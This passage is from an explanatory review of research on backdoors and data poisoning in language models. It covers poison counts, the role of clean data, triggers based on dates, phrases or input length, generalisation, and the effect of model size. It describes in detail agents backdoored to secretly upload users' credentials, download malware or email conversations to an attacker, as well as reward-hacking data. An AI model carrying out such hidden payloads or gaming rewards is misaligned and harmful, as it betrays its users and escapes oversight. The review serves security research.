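The number of steps cannot be the whole explanation either. In another test, the researchers trained Pythia on batches of only poisoned examples, and the backdoor worked well after four steps (one batch each, about 4,100 examples in total). In the 72 models trained from scratch, the backdoor took more than 100 poisoned documents, probably almost all in separate batches. The comparison is loose because the payloads and learning rates differed, but it suggests that a model can learn a backdoor from a few steps with many poisoned examples or from many steps with few.

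In the test with fully poisoned batches, Souly and colleagues started from versions of Pythia that had already trained on 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 clean batches, and used the same learning rate for each. All three learned the backdoor from about the same number of poisoned batches, so four times as much clean training gave no extra protection.

### Fine-tuning with up to 100,000 clean examples

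Souly and colleagues found a similar pattern when they fine-tuned the open-weight model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. Each dataset contained ordinary questions and answers, poisoned examples, and as many harmful requests without the trigger, each followed by a refusal. The amount of clean data ranged from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The researchers trained for one epoch with a batch size of 32 and repeated each setting five times.

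The attack success rate depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. One model trained on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned, complied with 96 percent of harmful requests that contained the trigger. It scored 75 percent on an easy science test, compared with 95 percent for the original model. Poisoning did not cause this drop, because a model trained on 1,000 clean examples scored only 50 percent.

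To summarise the Llama results, the researchers had a program search for a simple formula that fitted them:

$$\text{ASR} \approx 0.86 \cdot n^{-0.86^{N_p}}$$

Here $n$ is the size of the dataset. As the poison count $N_p$ rises, $0.86^{N_p}$ shrinks rapidly towards zero, which brings the ASR close to its maximum of 86 percent whatever the size of the dataset. Solving the formula for the poison count gives

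$$N_p \approx \frac{\ln\!\left(\dfrac{\ln n}{\ln(0.86/\text{ASR})}\right)}{\ln(1/0.86)}$$

The dataset size appears inside two logarithms in the formula, so it has very little effect on how many poisoned examples are needed. For an attack success rate of 80 percent, the formula gives about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000, 32 in 10,000 and 34 in 100,000. If the attack needed a fixed share of the data, the largest dataset would need about 3,000.

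The formula shows this slow growth better than it predicts exact counts. Souly and colleagues warn that many formulas fit such data and that small changes to the data can produce a different one. Their formula for a German-switching backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo, a closed model from OpenAI, predicts an ASR of 80 percent with 32 to 37 poisoned examples. The experiments needed more, perhaps because the published constants are rounded.

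In those experiments, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public service on 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The attack success rate passed 80 percent with 50 to 90 poisoned examples at all three sizes. That is 5 to 9 percent of the smallest dataset but 0.05 to 0.09 percent of the largest. GPT-3.5-turbo needed more poisoned examples than Llama to learn to comply with harmful requests, but OpenAI does not publish enough about its fine-tuning method to determine why.

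The learning rate mattered more than the amount of clean data. With a dataset of 1,000 examples, the researchers needed 20 poisoned examples to push GPT-3.5-turbo's attack success rate above 80 percent, but 90 when they cut the learning rate to a sixteenth. The number of poisoned examples needed is therefore "near-constant" only if the rest of the training stays the same.

### When clean data does protect the model

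In all these fine-tuning experiments, the poisoned examples were mixed randomly with the clean ones. Souly and colleagues also trained Llama with all the poisoned examples at the beginning or end of training. Random mixing worked best. Poisoned examples at the beginning mostly failed, because the clean training that followed gradually removed the backdoor. Those at the end worked well if there were at least 100 and the learning rate stayed constant. If the learning rate fell steadily during training, they had little effect, because the last steps changed the model too little.

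One result contradicts the idea that only the count matters. Twenty poisoned examples could create a backdoor in Llama when they came at the start of fine-tuning, but not when they came after thousands of clean examples. When the poisoned examples came last, Llama needed fewer of them if it had first trained on a dataset of 1,000 examples instead of 10,000. Souly and colleagues have no good explanation, but they suspect that clean fine-tuning moves the weights to a point from which the backdoor is harder to learn. Pythia showed no such effect, perhaps because its earlier clean training continued the same pretraining, or because it received thousands of poisoned examples.

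The amount of clean data can also matter when there are barely enough poisoned examples for the attack to work. Twenty poisoned examples worked on two of Wang and colleagues' code summarisers in a dataset of 300,000, but almost never worked in one of about 454,000. The drop is large for a dataset only one and a half times as big, and chance may have contributed, since runs near the threshold can differ widely.

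The content of the clean data matters too. Examples that show the trigger followed by normal code, like those in Tran and colleagues' failed single-run attack, contradict the poisoned ones, while unrelated clean data does not. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that clean examples closely resembling the poisoned ones can even strengthen a backdoor. Their attack still needed a minimum number of poisoned examples, about 500 for Qwen3-8B in one experiment with 100,000 clean examples, so the same share could work in a large dataset and fail completely in a small one.

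### A backdoor that needed at least 750 examples

*SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) varied the numbers of clean and poisoned examples separately for a more complicated backdoor. The fine-tuned models were agents, which can issue tool calls (commands that other software runs). The trigger was a system date in 2026, and the payload was an unauthorised tool call that uploaded the user's credentials to outside storage.

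The researchers generated thousands of conversations in which an agent carries out software tasks, and used 3,181 of them for training. Each conversation had two versions. The clean version had a date before 2026 and only the requested tool calls. The poisoned version had a date in 2026 and one extra tool call, which made the same upload every time. The agent's messages to the user were identical in both versions, so they never mentioned the upload.

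Pallakonda and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, an open-weight model with 4 billion parameters, for two epochs using LoRA and a batch size of 32. After training on all 3,181 pairs, the model made the unauthorised call in 99.6 percent of conversations with the trigger and 0.3 percent of those without it. It also almost always completed the requested work. None of its replies to triggered requests mentioned the upload.

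To find out how much data the backdoor required, they trained 161 versions of the model with 25 to 3,181 poisoned examples and 795 to 3,181 clean ones. They counted the backdoor as installed if the attack success rate was at least 90 percent, which happened in 63 runs. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached that threshold, even when those examples made up as much as 49 percent of the data. Successful runs became common from about 1,000 poisoned examples.

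The next table groups the same runs by poison share.

| Poison share | Runs | Runs with the backdoor installed |
|---|---|---|
| 0–15% | 18 | 0 (0%) |
| 15–25% | 29 | 2 (7%) |
| 25–35% | 48 | 22 (46%) |
| 35–45% | 17 | 6 (35%) |
| 45–55% | 25 | 12 (48%) |
| 55–65% | 20 | 17 (85%) |
| 65–100% | 4 | 4 (100%) |

Success generally rises with the share, so Pallakonda and colleagues overstate the case when they say that these figures show no steady trend. The one drop, between 35 and 45 percent, could easily be chance with so few runs. Some rise is likely even if only the count matters, because the amount of clean data varied just fourfold, so runs with a higher share tended to have more poisoned examples. The better evidence for the count over the share is that some runs failed with nearly half their data poisoned, while others succeeded with less than a quarter.

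Even well above 1,000 poisoned examples, success depended partly on luck. Four runs used the same 2,000 poisoned and 2,386 clean examples and differed only in their random seeds:

| Final training loss | ASR |
|---|---|
| 0.2743 | 99.7% |
| 0.2763 | 88.6% |
| 0.2767 | 99.6% |
| 0.2809 | 23.1% |

The losses differ by less than 0.007, so a company monitoring the loss while training on poisoned data would get no useful warning. This is probably because the loss averages over everything the agent writes in a conversation, while the backdoor affects only whether one extra call appears.

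The amount of clean data strongly affected whether the backdoor stayed hidden. Among runs with a successful backdoor, 36 had at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, and 31 of those had a false activation rate of 2 percent or less. Only 7 of the 27 with more poisoned examples than clean ones had a rate that low. For successful runs with 795 clean examples, the median false activation rate was 94 percent.

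This is probably because a model that ignores the date does best by giving the payload a probability equal to its share of the examples, as with the year-triggered web page. In this sweep, the researchers had the model always choose its most likely next token. A model that has not learned to use the date will therefore make the unauthorised call in every conversation once more than half of the examples are poisoned, and in none before that.

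Many of the runs that Pallakonda and colleagues counted as installed did not produce a backdoor in the usual sense, because the model made the unauthorised call with or without the trigger. Only 38 of the 63 had a false activation rate of 2 percent or less. This helps to explain the high success rates at the bottom of the table of poison shares, since a model that always makes the call has an ASR of 100 percent.

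The sweep also never tested a small number of poisoned examples in a dataset where they were the majority. Every run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples had at least 795 clean ones. The minimum of 750 therefore applies to mostly clean datasets, which are also the ones an attacker would want. Someone who publishes a backdoored model can add clean examples to its training data, and an attacker who contributes to a large dataset will usually add fewer poisoned examples than it has clean ones.

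### Why one backdoor needed 50 examples and another 750

Both groups found that the number of poisoned examples predicts a backdoor's success better than their share of the data, and that adding clean data does little to stop the backdoor once there are enough poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues tested this over a much wider range, with up to 100 times as much clean data. Pallakonda and colleagues extended it to a harmful action by an agent, but tested only one model size, one trigger and one payload.

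GPT-3.5-turbo learned to switch to German with 50 to 90 poisoned examples, while no Qwen3-4B agent learned to upload credentials with fewer than 750. Part of the gap comes from different definitions of success (an attack success rate of 80 percent in one case and 90 percent in the other), but that is unlikely to explain a tenfold difference.

The trigger is a more likely cause. In their fine-tuning experiments, Souly and colleagues used three Latin-like words that would hardly ever appear in clean data. In SilentCall, every training example has a date, and 2026 differs by only one digit from the 2025 in many clean examples. Apart from the date, the clean and poisoned versions of each conversation are identical up to the first poisoned tool call. The model therefore has to learn that a small difference in the year changes what it should do, and until it does, the clean and poisoned examples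 train it toward conflicting behavior.

The payload probably contributes as well. GPT-3.5-turbo could already write German, and Llama could already answer questions, so the backdoor only had to change when they did so. The agent had to learn to add an unrequested command with an exact destination to its normal work. Malicious code does not always take hundreds of examples, though. Hossen and colleagues succeeded with about 80 when the trigger was a fixed phrase, which suggests that SilentCall's date trigger also made its backdoor harder to learn.

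Another possible cause of the gap is how densely the poisoned examples were packed into batches. The GPT-3.5-turbo experiments used a batch size of one, so 50 poisoned examples gave 50 separate training steps. SilentCall packed many into each batch of 32, which Souly and colleagues found to be less efficient. But density is unlikely to explain the whole gap. A run with 750 poisoned and 795 clean examples takes about 97 steps over two epochs, and nearly all its batches contain poisoned examples. That is slightly more than the 50 to 90 poisoned steps that were enough for GPT-3.5-turbo.

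No experiment has changed these factors one at a time. For example, training the SilentCall agent with a rare phrase instead of the date would show how much of the difference comes from the trigger. Until someone does this, a threshold measured on one backdoor is a poor guide to another, even though the number of poisoned examples is a better measure than their share for both.

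## Does the backdoor work on new prompts and stay silent on the rest?

Backdoors usually work on new prompts of the kind the attacker trained on. Keeping them silent on other prompts is harder, and depends largely on including clean examples in the training data that resemble the poisoned ones but lack the trigger. Without such examples, a model may misbehave on ordinary prompts or, in some experiments, never learn the backdoor at all. For code, there is good evidence that backdoors transfer to new tasks but little that they transfer to new programming languages, and tests on new types of flaw seem to be missing.

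### Testing for a rule

A backdoored model has to produce the payload on tasks that were not in its training data, and only when the trigger is present. In the year-based example, a model could produce flawed code on every poisoned training prompt for four reasons, and only testing on new prompts can distinguish them.

| What the model learned | New task, 2024 | New task, 2023 | New task, 2042 |
|---|---|---|---|
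| The training answers by heart | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Always write the flaw | Flawed | Flawed | Flawed |
| Write the flaw in unfamiliar years | Flawed | Safe | Flawed |
| Write the flaw in 2024 | Flawed | Safe | Safe |

A memorised answer fails on new tasks because it was written for a different program. A model that has memorised a flawed greeting page can't reuse it for a search form, where the user's text enters the code in a different place. Fixed payloads work on new tasks more easily, since a line that prints a message, for example, fits into almost any program.

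Raghuram, Kesidis and Miller (2024), in *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models*, tested transfer and near-triggers on a small model that labels reviews as positive or negative. They added the phrase "tell me seriously" to the end of 181 positive film reviews without changing the labels. The poisoned model called 99 percent of negative reviews positive when they ended with the phrase, compared with 10 percent for a model fine-tuned without poisoning. On three other collections of film, business and product reviews, the rate was 73 to 85 percent.

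The word "seriously" alone triggered the backdoor only 21 percent of the time on the original collection, so the model had mostly learned the whole phrase. Moving the phrase to the start of the review cut the rate to 68 percent on the original collection and to between 23 and 37 percent on the others, because the model had also partly learned the phrase's position.

### When clean data creates the backdoor

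*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke et al., November 2026) describes poisoned examples that had little or no effect until the researchers added clean ones. For the main experiment, they told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They kept only replies that were plain lists of numbers, so no training example contained a German word. The same model, without the German instruction, wrote the clean lists for users with other names or no name.

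They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of Qwen3-8B on these lists and asked it ordinary questions. Researchers call such transfer through seemingly unrelated data subliminal learning. After training on 5,000 poisoned lists alone, the model never answered in German. When they added 100,000 clean lists to the training data, it answered in German 72 percent of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it mentioned another name or none. When they removed the names from all the examples, the German answers disappeared in all nine settings they tried.

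They found the same pattern in three other kinds of experiment.

| Experiment | Poisoned examples | Clean examples added | Behaviour with trigger, poisoned data only | Behaviour with trigger, mixed data | Behaviour without trigger, mixed data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German answers, Qwen3-8B | 5,000 | 100,000 | 0% | 72% | 0% |
| Old bird names, Qwen3-8B | 600 | 20,000 | 8% | 72% | 6% or less |
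| Old bird names, Gemma-3-4B | 600 | 20,000 | 10% or less | 77% | 6% or less |
| Reward hacking, Qwen3-8B | 970 alone, 194 in the mixture | 776 | 7% | 16% | 4.5% |
| Digit classifier | 500 | 9,000 | 10% | 61% | 0.3% or less |

In the bird-name experiment, the poisoned examples answered Michael's requests for a bird species with obsolete names from an 1838 book. The clean examples answered James's and Alice's requests with names from the same book that are still in use. Models trained on the mixture began answering Michael's unrelated questions as if it were the nineteenth century. The percentages are probably too high, because an AI judge scored the answers leniently. A person checked 220 of Gemma's answers that the judge had counted and found a consistent persona in only 56 percent.

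In the reward-hacking examples, a system prompt asked the model to care only about passing, and the model gamed the scoring rule of a small task. The researchers then measured how often models gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. Under that prompt, the untrained model did so 4.3 percent of the time, and training on poisoned examples alone barely changed the rate. Replacing 776 of the 970 poisoned examples with clean ones more than doubled it, to 15.7 percent. Under a similar prompt that did not mention passing a test, the rate was 9.5 percent, so the backdoor did not need the exact trigger prompt.

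The digit classifier shows the effect of clean examples most clearly. The poisoned examples were handwritten digits from 0 to 4 with a white patch in one corner and the label 7. The training data also included ordinary examples of 5, 6, 8 and 9. Without clean examples of 0 to 4, the model classified nearly all patched digits from 0 to 4 as 7, but also misclassified 84 percent of the unpatched ones. It had mainly learned to label these digits as 7, so the patch had little effect on 5, 6, 8 and 9. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled digits from 0 to 4 stopped the errors on unpatched digits and made the patch work on 61 percent of the digits that had never been poisoned.

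**Training steps.** Adding clean data also makes training longer, which could have explained the German result. To check, Clarke and colleagues trained on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone for 8,210 steps, as many as in the largest mixture, and still got no German answers. Training on 100,000 poisoned lists for nearly as long produced at most 4 percent German answers. They did not repeat these checks for the smaller mixtures. In the reward-hacking and digit experiments, every run had the same number of steps.

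The check for the bird names is weaker. When Gemma was trained for the same number of steps with 100 poisoned examples instead of 600, it showed the persona only 8 percent of the time. This shows that long training on mostly clean data is not enough, but it doesn't show what longer training on the 600 poisoned examples alone would do.

With 100,000 clean lists, 400 poisoned ones produced no German answers. The rate of German answers at the end of training was 18 percent with 500 poisoned lists and 70 percent with 1,500. With 500 poisoned lists, all nine runs with batches of 16, 32 or 64 examples failed, while some runs with batches of 128 or 256 succeeded. Wang and colleagues found the opposite for code summarisers, where small batches helped the attacker.

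Clarke and colleagues note that the backdoor began to appear when batches averaged about one poisoned example. Below that level, extra clean data weakened it. With 500 poisoned lists and a batch size of 128, the backdoor's highest rates in two runs were 10 and 24 percent with 25,000 clean lists, but 0 and 2 percent with 200,000.

Clean data consisting of general instructions and answers did not work as a substitute for clean number lists or bird names. In the reward-hacking experiment, this general data had a weaker effect than clean answers to the same kind of task, and maths problems had no effect.

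### A regression with two features

Clarke and colleagues explain these results with a simple statistical model. Each training example has a task feature, such as a request to continue a list of numbers, and may also have a trigger feature, such as the name Michael. Every poisoned example has both, so the poisoned data cannot show which feature goes with the behaviour.

Let $\theta$ be the strength of the behaviour in the poisoned examples. Training divides it into a part $b_{\text{task}}$ assigned to the task and a part $b_{\text{trig}}$ assigned to the trigger. Ignoring noise, the fitted values minimise

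$$n_p(\theta - b_{\text{task}} - b_{\text{trig}})^2 + q\,n_c\,b_{\text{task}}^2 + a\,b_{\text{task}}^2 + c\,b_{\text{trig}}^2$$

where $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples. The first term is the error on the poisoned examples, which depends only on the sum of the two parts. The second is the error on the clean examples, which have the task but not the behaviour. The number $q$ measures how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one, from 0 for unrelated data to 1 for the same task.

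The last two terms are a penalty for moving away from the original model. Clarke and colleagues assume that $a$ is much smaller than $c$. The task shapes the whole prompt and answer, so a small change in the model's response to it can produce the behaviour, whereas a single name needs a larger change. Setting the derivatives to zero gives

$$n_p(\theta - b_{\text{task}} - b_{\text{trig}}) = (a + q\,n_c)\,b_{\text{task}} = c\,b_{\text{trig}}$$

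and solving for the fraction $L$ of the behaviour assigned to the trigger gives

$$L = \frac{b_{\text{trig}}}{\theta} = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{c}{n_p} + \dfrac{c}{a + q\,n_c}}$$

Clarke and colleagues illustrate the formula with $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$. With 5,000 poisoned examples, it gives these results:

| Clean examples | Assigned to the trigger | Assigned to the task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 96% |
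| 100,000 of the same task | 76% | 1% |
| 100,000 unrelated | 3% | 96% |

An ordinary question to the German model contains no number list, so only the part assigned to the trigger can affect the answer. This is why the model trained on poisoned data alone seems unchanged. The formula also explains why the backdoor needs a minimum number of poisoned examples. With 400 poisoned examples, $L$ cannot rise above 21 percent, no matter how much clean data the researchers add.

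Measurements inside two of the German models support this explanation. Clarke and colleagues measured how far each model's internal state had moved from the original model's in the direction that a German instruction produces. The model trained only on poisoned lists had moved slightly in that direction whatever name the prompt used. The model trained on the mixture had moved about six times as far for Michael and hardly at all for other names.

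However, the formula predicts that poisoned data alone will never create the backdoor, whereas Gemma learned to answer Michael in German from 50,000 or more poisoned lists without any clean ones. The formula also leaves out batches, which affected the minimum count.

For code backdoors, the part assigned to the task matters more, because an attacker usually wants the payload on the same kind of task as in training. If a prompt sets that kind of task and contains the trigger, the two parts add up to 99 percent without clean data and 77 percent with 100,000 clean examples, using the constants above. Without the trigger, the same clean examples reduce the behaviour from 96 percent to 1 percent. Clean data should therefore do little to strengthen a typical code backdoor, but much to keep it from activating on ordinary prompts.

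Another experiment by Clarke and colleagues fits this prediction. They trained Qwen3-8B on risky financial advice, in which the bad behaviour is visible in the examples, as it is in most code backdoors. The model misbehaved even without clean data. After training on 1,500 poisoned examples with no trigger, it gave harmful answers to other questions 19 to 25 percent of the time. When they trained it on 6,000 poisoned examples with a made-up tag as the trigger, plus 30,000 clean examples, it gave harmful answers 39 to 44 percent of the time with the tag and less than 4 percent without it.

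### Agents that run the payload without the trigger

A backdoored agent trained on too little clean data can misbehave even without the trigger. In their study of the fine-tuning lifecycle, Li and colleagues trained agents to carry out operating-system tasks. The trigger was "you know" at the end of the user's request, and the payload was a command that downloads a malicious program. They trained each model on 156 clean examples and either 156 or 31 poisoned ones. They used full fine-tuning because LoRA did not produce an effective backdoor in these models.

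| Model | ASR, 156 poisoned | False activation, 156 poisoned | ASR, 31 poisoned | False activation, 31 poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 100% | 5% | 90% | 0% |
| Llama 3B | 100% | 100% | 20% | 15% |
| Llama 3B, instruction-tuned | 100% | 85% | 70% | 35% |
| Qwen 4B | 100% | 70% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 4B, instruction-tuned | 100% | 100% | 15% | 0% |

With 156 poisoned examples, every model ran the malicious command whenever the trigger was present, but only the smallest model usually left it out when the trigger was absent. The others still did the requested work in those cases, so a user who checked only the result might not notice the extra command. With 31 poisoned examples, the smallest model again had a working backdoor, while the larger ones had an unreliable backdoor or none. The figures are all multiples of five percent, which suggests about 20 test prompts of each kind, so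 they are rough.

Li and colleagues suggest that full fine-tuning led the larger models to learn the command as a general behavior, but the shortage of clean data probably mattered at least as much. In the same study, they used full fine-tuning to make Llama 1B, Llama 3B and Qwen 4B add a harmless printed message to answers about Python, poisoning about 520 (1 percent) of 52,000 general instructions. The message appeared in 65 to 72 percent of answers about Python and in at most 1.5 percent of answers about comparable topics. Full fine-tuning can therefore produce a selective backdoor when there are enough clean examples, although this payload was also simpler. The SilentCall agent, trained with LoRA, also produced its payload on ordinary prompts when clean examples were scarce.

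### When the trigger is the length of the input

*MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, May 2026) uses the number of tokens in the input as the trigger. Language models have to track each token's position to distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog", and these positions also give them information about the input's length.

Most of the experiments used models that sort news articles into four topics, and the backdoor made them choose one fixed target topic. It activated when the input was above a certain length, within a range of lengths, or at one exact length. Across four open-weight models with roughly 4 to 7 billion parameters, the attack success rate (ASR) was above 96 percent for all three triggers. An unpoisoned model chose the target topic about 25 percent of the time. The ASR averaged 91 percent with 90 poisoned examples and approached 100 percent when about 5 percent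 of the data was poisoned.

Wen and colleagues also tested Gemma-3 models with 270 million, 1 billion, 4 billion and 12 billion parameters. The attack success rate was close to 100 percent at every size, and the largest model lost only half a percentage point of accuracy on ordinary inputs. Since every model was near the maximum, these results cannot show whether larger models need fewer poisoned examples.

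The researchers checked that the models were responding to length, and not to some feature of longer articles, by changing the position numbers a model receives without changing the text. The backdoor was meant to activate at 90 tokens. On articles of 30 to 60 tokens, the model chose the attacker's topic 24 percent of the time, about as often as chance. Doubling the spacing between the position numbers raised this to 82 percent, and tripling it raised it to 100 percent. Adding the same amount to every position number had no effect, so the model was using the distances between tokens.

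The payload can also adapt to new inputs. In a version of the backdoor that reveals the system prompt, the poisoned examples used only ten system prompts, but the model later copied out prompts it had never seen, including many random strings of characters. If it had just memorised its training answers, it would have repeated one of the original ten.

The same version shows that a length trigger can be imprecise. The backdoor was meant to activate at 64 tokens, but the model revealed the prompt 15 percent of the time at 60 tokens and reached 100 percent only at 67. Training on more clean examples just below the threshold sharpened the boundary for the topic backdoor, but made the payload slightly less reliable above the threshold.

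Clean examples that are long enough to contain the trigger weaken the backdoor. Increasing their number from 20 to 100 cut the ASR from 97 to 78 percent for an exact length, but only from 98 to 95 percent for a minimum length.

Ordinary use can also set off a backdoor triggered by conversation length. Wen and colleagues trained a model to issue a command that emails the conversation to an attacker once the conversation is long enough. The model attempted this with the correct text in 1 percent of simulated conversations under 500 tokens and 75 percent of those with at least 700.

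### What the experiments show for code

Code backdoors often work on new tasks of the same kind. Mada's models added their printed line to new kernel files, and the assistants trained by Hossen and colleagues added malicious snippets to new programs. Success can fall when the new code differs more from the training examples, as it did for the formatting-triggered flaws on randomly chosen real code.

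*Transferable Backdoor Attacks for Code Models via Sharpness-Aware Adversarial Perturbation* (2026) reports that earlier work on code backdoors assumed the attacker's examples come from the same distribution as the rest of the victim's training data. Someone who plants code in a public repository cannot count on this, so many published tests may make attacks look more transferable than they are.

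*Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, a defence paper, provides the best evidence on other programming languages. It trained a year-triggered backdoor on examples in several languages, excluding JavaScript, and tested it on 32 JavaScript tasks. The paper's defence later cut the share of insecure answers by 73 percentage points in a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and by 63 points in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, so both models must have been writing insecure JavaScript in most cases before the defence.

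This shows that a backdoor can cross from one programming language to another, but the conditions favoured the attacker. The researchers controlled the training and added terms to the loss. The prompts also named the type of security flaw, so the models did not have to work out which one suited each task.

None of these experiments trained a model on one type of flaw and tested whether the trigger also produced another. Tran and colleagues used a separate dataset for each flaw, and the JavaScript experiment trained and tested on a variety of flaws. In the reward-hacking experiment, training on examples of gaming small tasks led to harmful answers on unrelated subjects, which suggests that some spread is possible, though this happened in only 16 percent of cases. A model trained to leave out input checks when the year is 2024 might therefore also write unsafe database commands under the same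 trigger. Testing this would require leaving one type of flaw out of the poisoned data, as the JavaScript experiment did with a language, and comparing how often that flaw appears with and without the trigger.

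## Are larger models easier to poison?

Larger models usually learn more of an attacker's behaviour than smaller ones from the same poisoned data, but there are many exceptions. For code backdoors, the average effect of model size is small and could be zero. The evidence that larger models need fewer poisoned examples is even weaker, and no published study has measured the minimum number needed for a code backdoor at several model sizes.

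### What "easier to poison" can mean

Papers use the phrase for four different claims, and each needs its own experiment.

| Claim | Comparison that would test it |
|---|---|
| A larger model learns more from the same poisoned dataset | The attack success rate (ASR) at each size after identical training |
| A larger model needs fewer poisoned examples | The smallest poison count that works at each size, with the same clean data |
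| A larger model needs no more poisoned examples, even though it trains on more clean data | The smallest poison count that works at each size, with clean data that grows with the model |
| A larger model keeps a backdoor longer | The ASR at each size before and after the same further training on clean data |

As the number of poisoned examples increases, the attack success rate (ASR) of a typical backdoor starts near zero, climbs steeply and then levels off. If a larger model has a higher ASR than a smaller one at every poison count, it also needs fewer examples to reach a given ASR. An experiment with a single poison count measures the difference in ASR at that count, but not how many fewer examples an attacker would need for the larger model.

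When attack success rate (ASR) rises steeply with the number of poisoned examples, a large difference in ASR between two models can correspond to a small difference in how many examples an attacker needs. In the code-repair experiments by Lee and colleagues, adding fewer than 50 poisoned examples made an erratic backdoor reliable. A larger model with a much higher ASR near that threshold might therefore require only a few dozen fewer examples than a smaller one.

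Some experiments cannot show an effect of size because they use so many poisoned examples that every model is on the flat top of the curve, where adding more barely raises the ASR. Mada's kernel backdoor and the length-triggered backdoors of Wen and colleagues worked almost every time at every size. When Pallakonda and colleagues trained on their full dataset, the credential-stealing agent had an ASR of 99.6 percent with 4 billion parameters and 99.7 percent with 8 billion.

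### Early results

*Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (2021) was an early report of a size trend, though it tested models that learn to match images with captions rather than language models. Among models with up to about 30 million parameters, larger ones were easier to poison and their results varied less.

The claim that larger language models are easier to poison goes back to Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*. They fine-tuned three sizes of Tk-Instruct, a model trained to follow written instructions, on about 500 examples from each of ten datasets. The trigger was the name "James Bond", and 100 poisoned examples taught the model to label negative texts containing it as positive. They then tested the models on negative texts from 13 tasks not in the training data.

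The model with 770 million parameters mislabelled about 40 percent of these texts, and the models with 3 billion and 11 billion mislabelled nearly all of them. This is good evidence of a difference between 770 million and 3 billion parameters, but it can't show whether 3 billion and 11 billion differ, because both were close to the maximum. Wan and colleagues also found that larger models reached the same error rate after fewer training steps. The larger models therefore learned faster from the same 100 examples, but this doesn't show that they needed fewer examples.

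A second attack, meant to make the model fail at any kind of task, gave the opposite result. When the trigger appeared, the model often produced a single character instead of a translation or summary. Inserting the trigger lowered the average score by 36.9 points at 770 million parameters but by only 25.0 points at 11 billion. Chance may account for some of this gap, because in a different test of the same attack, the drop ranged from 8 to 43.5 points across training runs when the poisoned examples covered 18 tasks.

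### Twenty-four open-weight models

Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, considered these results too mixed and too few to settle the question, since they came from three sizes of one model and had no statistical analysis. They fine-tuned 24 open-weight models from eight families, with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Each dataset had 5,000 examples, of which 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 (0 to 2 percent) were poisoned. They trained every model for five epochs using a memory-saving version of LoRA, with a batch size of 4 and the same learning rate.

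There were three kinds of dataset:

- **Harmful requests.** The clean examples were passages from books, and the poisoned ones were helpful answers to harmful requests.
- **Political bias.** The clean examples were again passages from books, and the poisoned ones were hostile answers to questions about Joe Biden.
- **Code backdoor.** The clean examples were safe web code for prompts that gave the year as 2024. The poisoned ones had a cross-site scripting flaw and gave the year as 2025.

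Only the code dataset contained a backdoor. The other two had no separate trigger, so the model learned from them to behave badly whenever a suitable question came up.

After each epoch, the researchers scored the model's answers to new prompts and subtracted its score before fine-tuning. They call the difference the learned score. To estimate the effect of size, they fitted a regression of the form

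$$\text{learned score} = \alpha_{\text{family}} + \gamma_{\text{share}} + \beta \log M + \text{error}$$

where $M$ is the number of parameters. The term $\alpha$ gives each model family its own average, and $\gamma$ does the same for each poison share. The coefficient $\beta$ therefore compares larger and smaller members of the same family that trained on the same amount of poison. A positive value means that larger models learned more.

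The coefficient is easier to interpret as a difference between the smallest and largest models. The paper does not give the base of the logarithm, but it is almost certainly natural. The graphs in the conference version, *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2025), mark model sizes at 1.3, 3.6, 9.7, 26.5 and 72 billion parameters, and each is about $e$ (2.718) times the one before. The largest model has 48 times as many parameters as the smallest, so for code the predicted difference is

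$$0.024 \times \ln\frac{72}{1.5} = 0.024 \times 3.87 \approx 0.09$$

The next table gives the results for all three datasets after five epochs.

| Dataset | Coefficient $\beta$ | Standard error | p-value | Predicted difference, 1.5B to 72B | Range of the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 0.063 | 0.020 | 0.001 | 0.24 | 0 to 1 |
| Political bias | 0.040 | 0.017 | 0.022 | 0.15 | −1 to 1 |
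| Code backdoor | 0.024 | 0.016 | 0.129 | 0.09 | −1 to 1 |

The p-value is the probability of an estimate at least this far from zero if model size had no effect. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant when its p-value is below 0.05. The code result was not significant after any of the five epochs. It came closest after the second, with a coefficient of 0.029 and a p-value of 0.056. Bowen and colleagues call the evidence that larger models learn the code backdoor faster "inconclusive but suggestive", but they state without qualification in their abstract that larger models are significantly more susceptible to poisoning.

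Making the model 48 times larger is predicted to raise the average score by 0.09, which is small on a scale where −1 means excellent safe code, 0 a useless answer and 1 excellent code with the flaw. Replacing one excellent safe answer in 20 with an excellent flawed one would raise the average slightly more, by 0.1. Given the standard error, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.03 to 0.21.

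The score also depends on both how often the code has the flaw and how good the code is otherwise, and both can change with model size. Suppose a small and a large model both write only safe code before fine-tuning, and both then write the flaw in half of their answers. If the small model's code earns half marks for quality and the large model's earns full marks, their learned scores are 0.5 and 1.0, even though the backdoor is equally reliable in both. Bowen and colleagues chose this kind of score because a model that writes better code can do more damage. But some of the 0.09 may therefore reflect better programming instead of a stronger link between the year and the flaw.

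The researchers also checked whether the effect of model size depended on the share of poisoned data. For code, they found no sign that it did (p = 0.60 after five epochs). They warn against reading much into this, since the lowest share they tested was 0.5 percent and an attacker who plants code on the web might achieve a far smaller one.

### Gemma-2 and the GPT models

One of the eight families, Google's Gemma-2, showed the opposite trend, with larger versions learning less from the poisoned data. The researchers singled it out only after seeing the results. The family that stands out most from a group tends to do so partly by chance, so its results tend to exaggerate how different it is. The researchers therefore applied a Bayesian correction that pulls each family's estimate towards the average of all eight.

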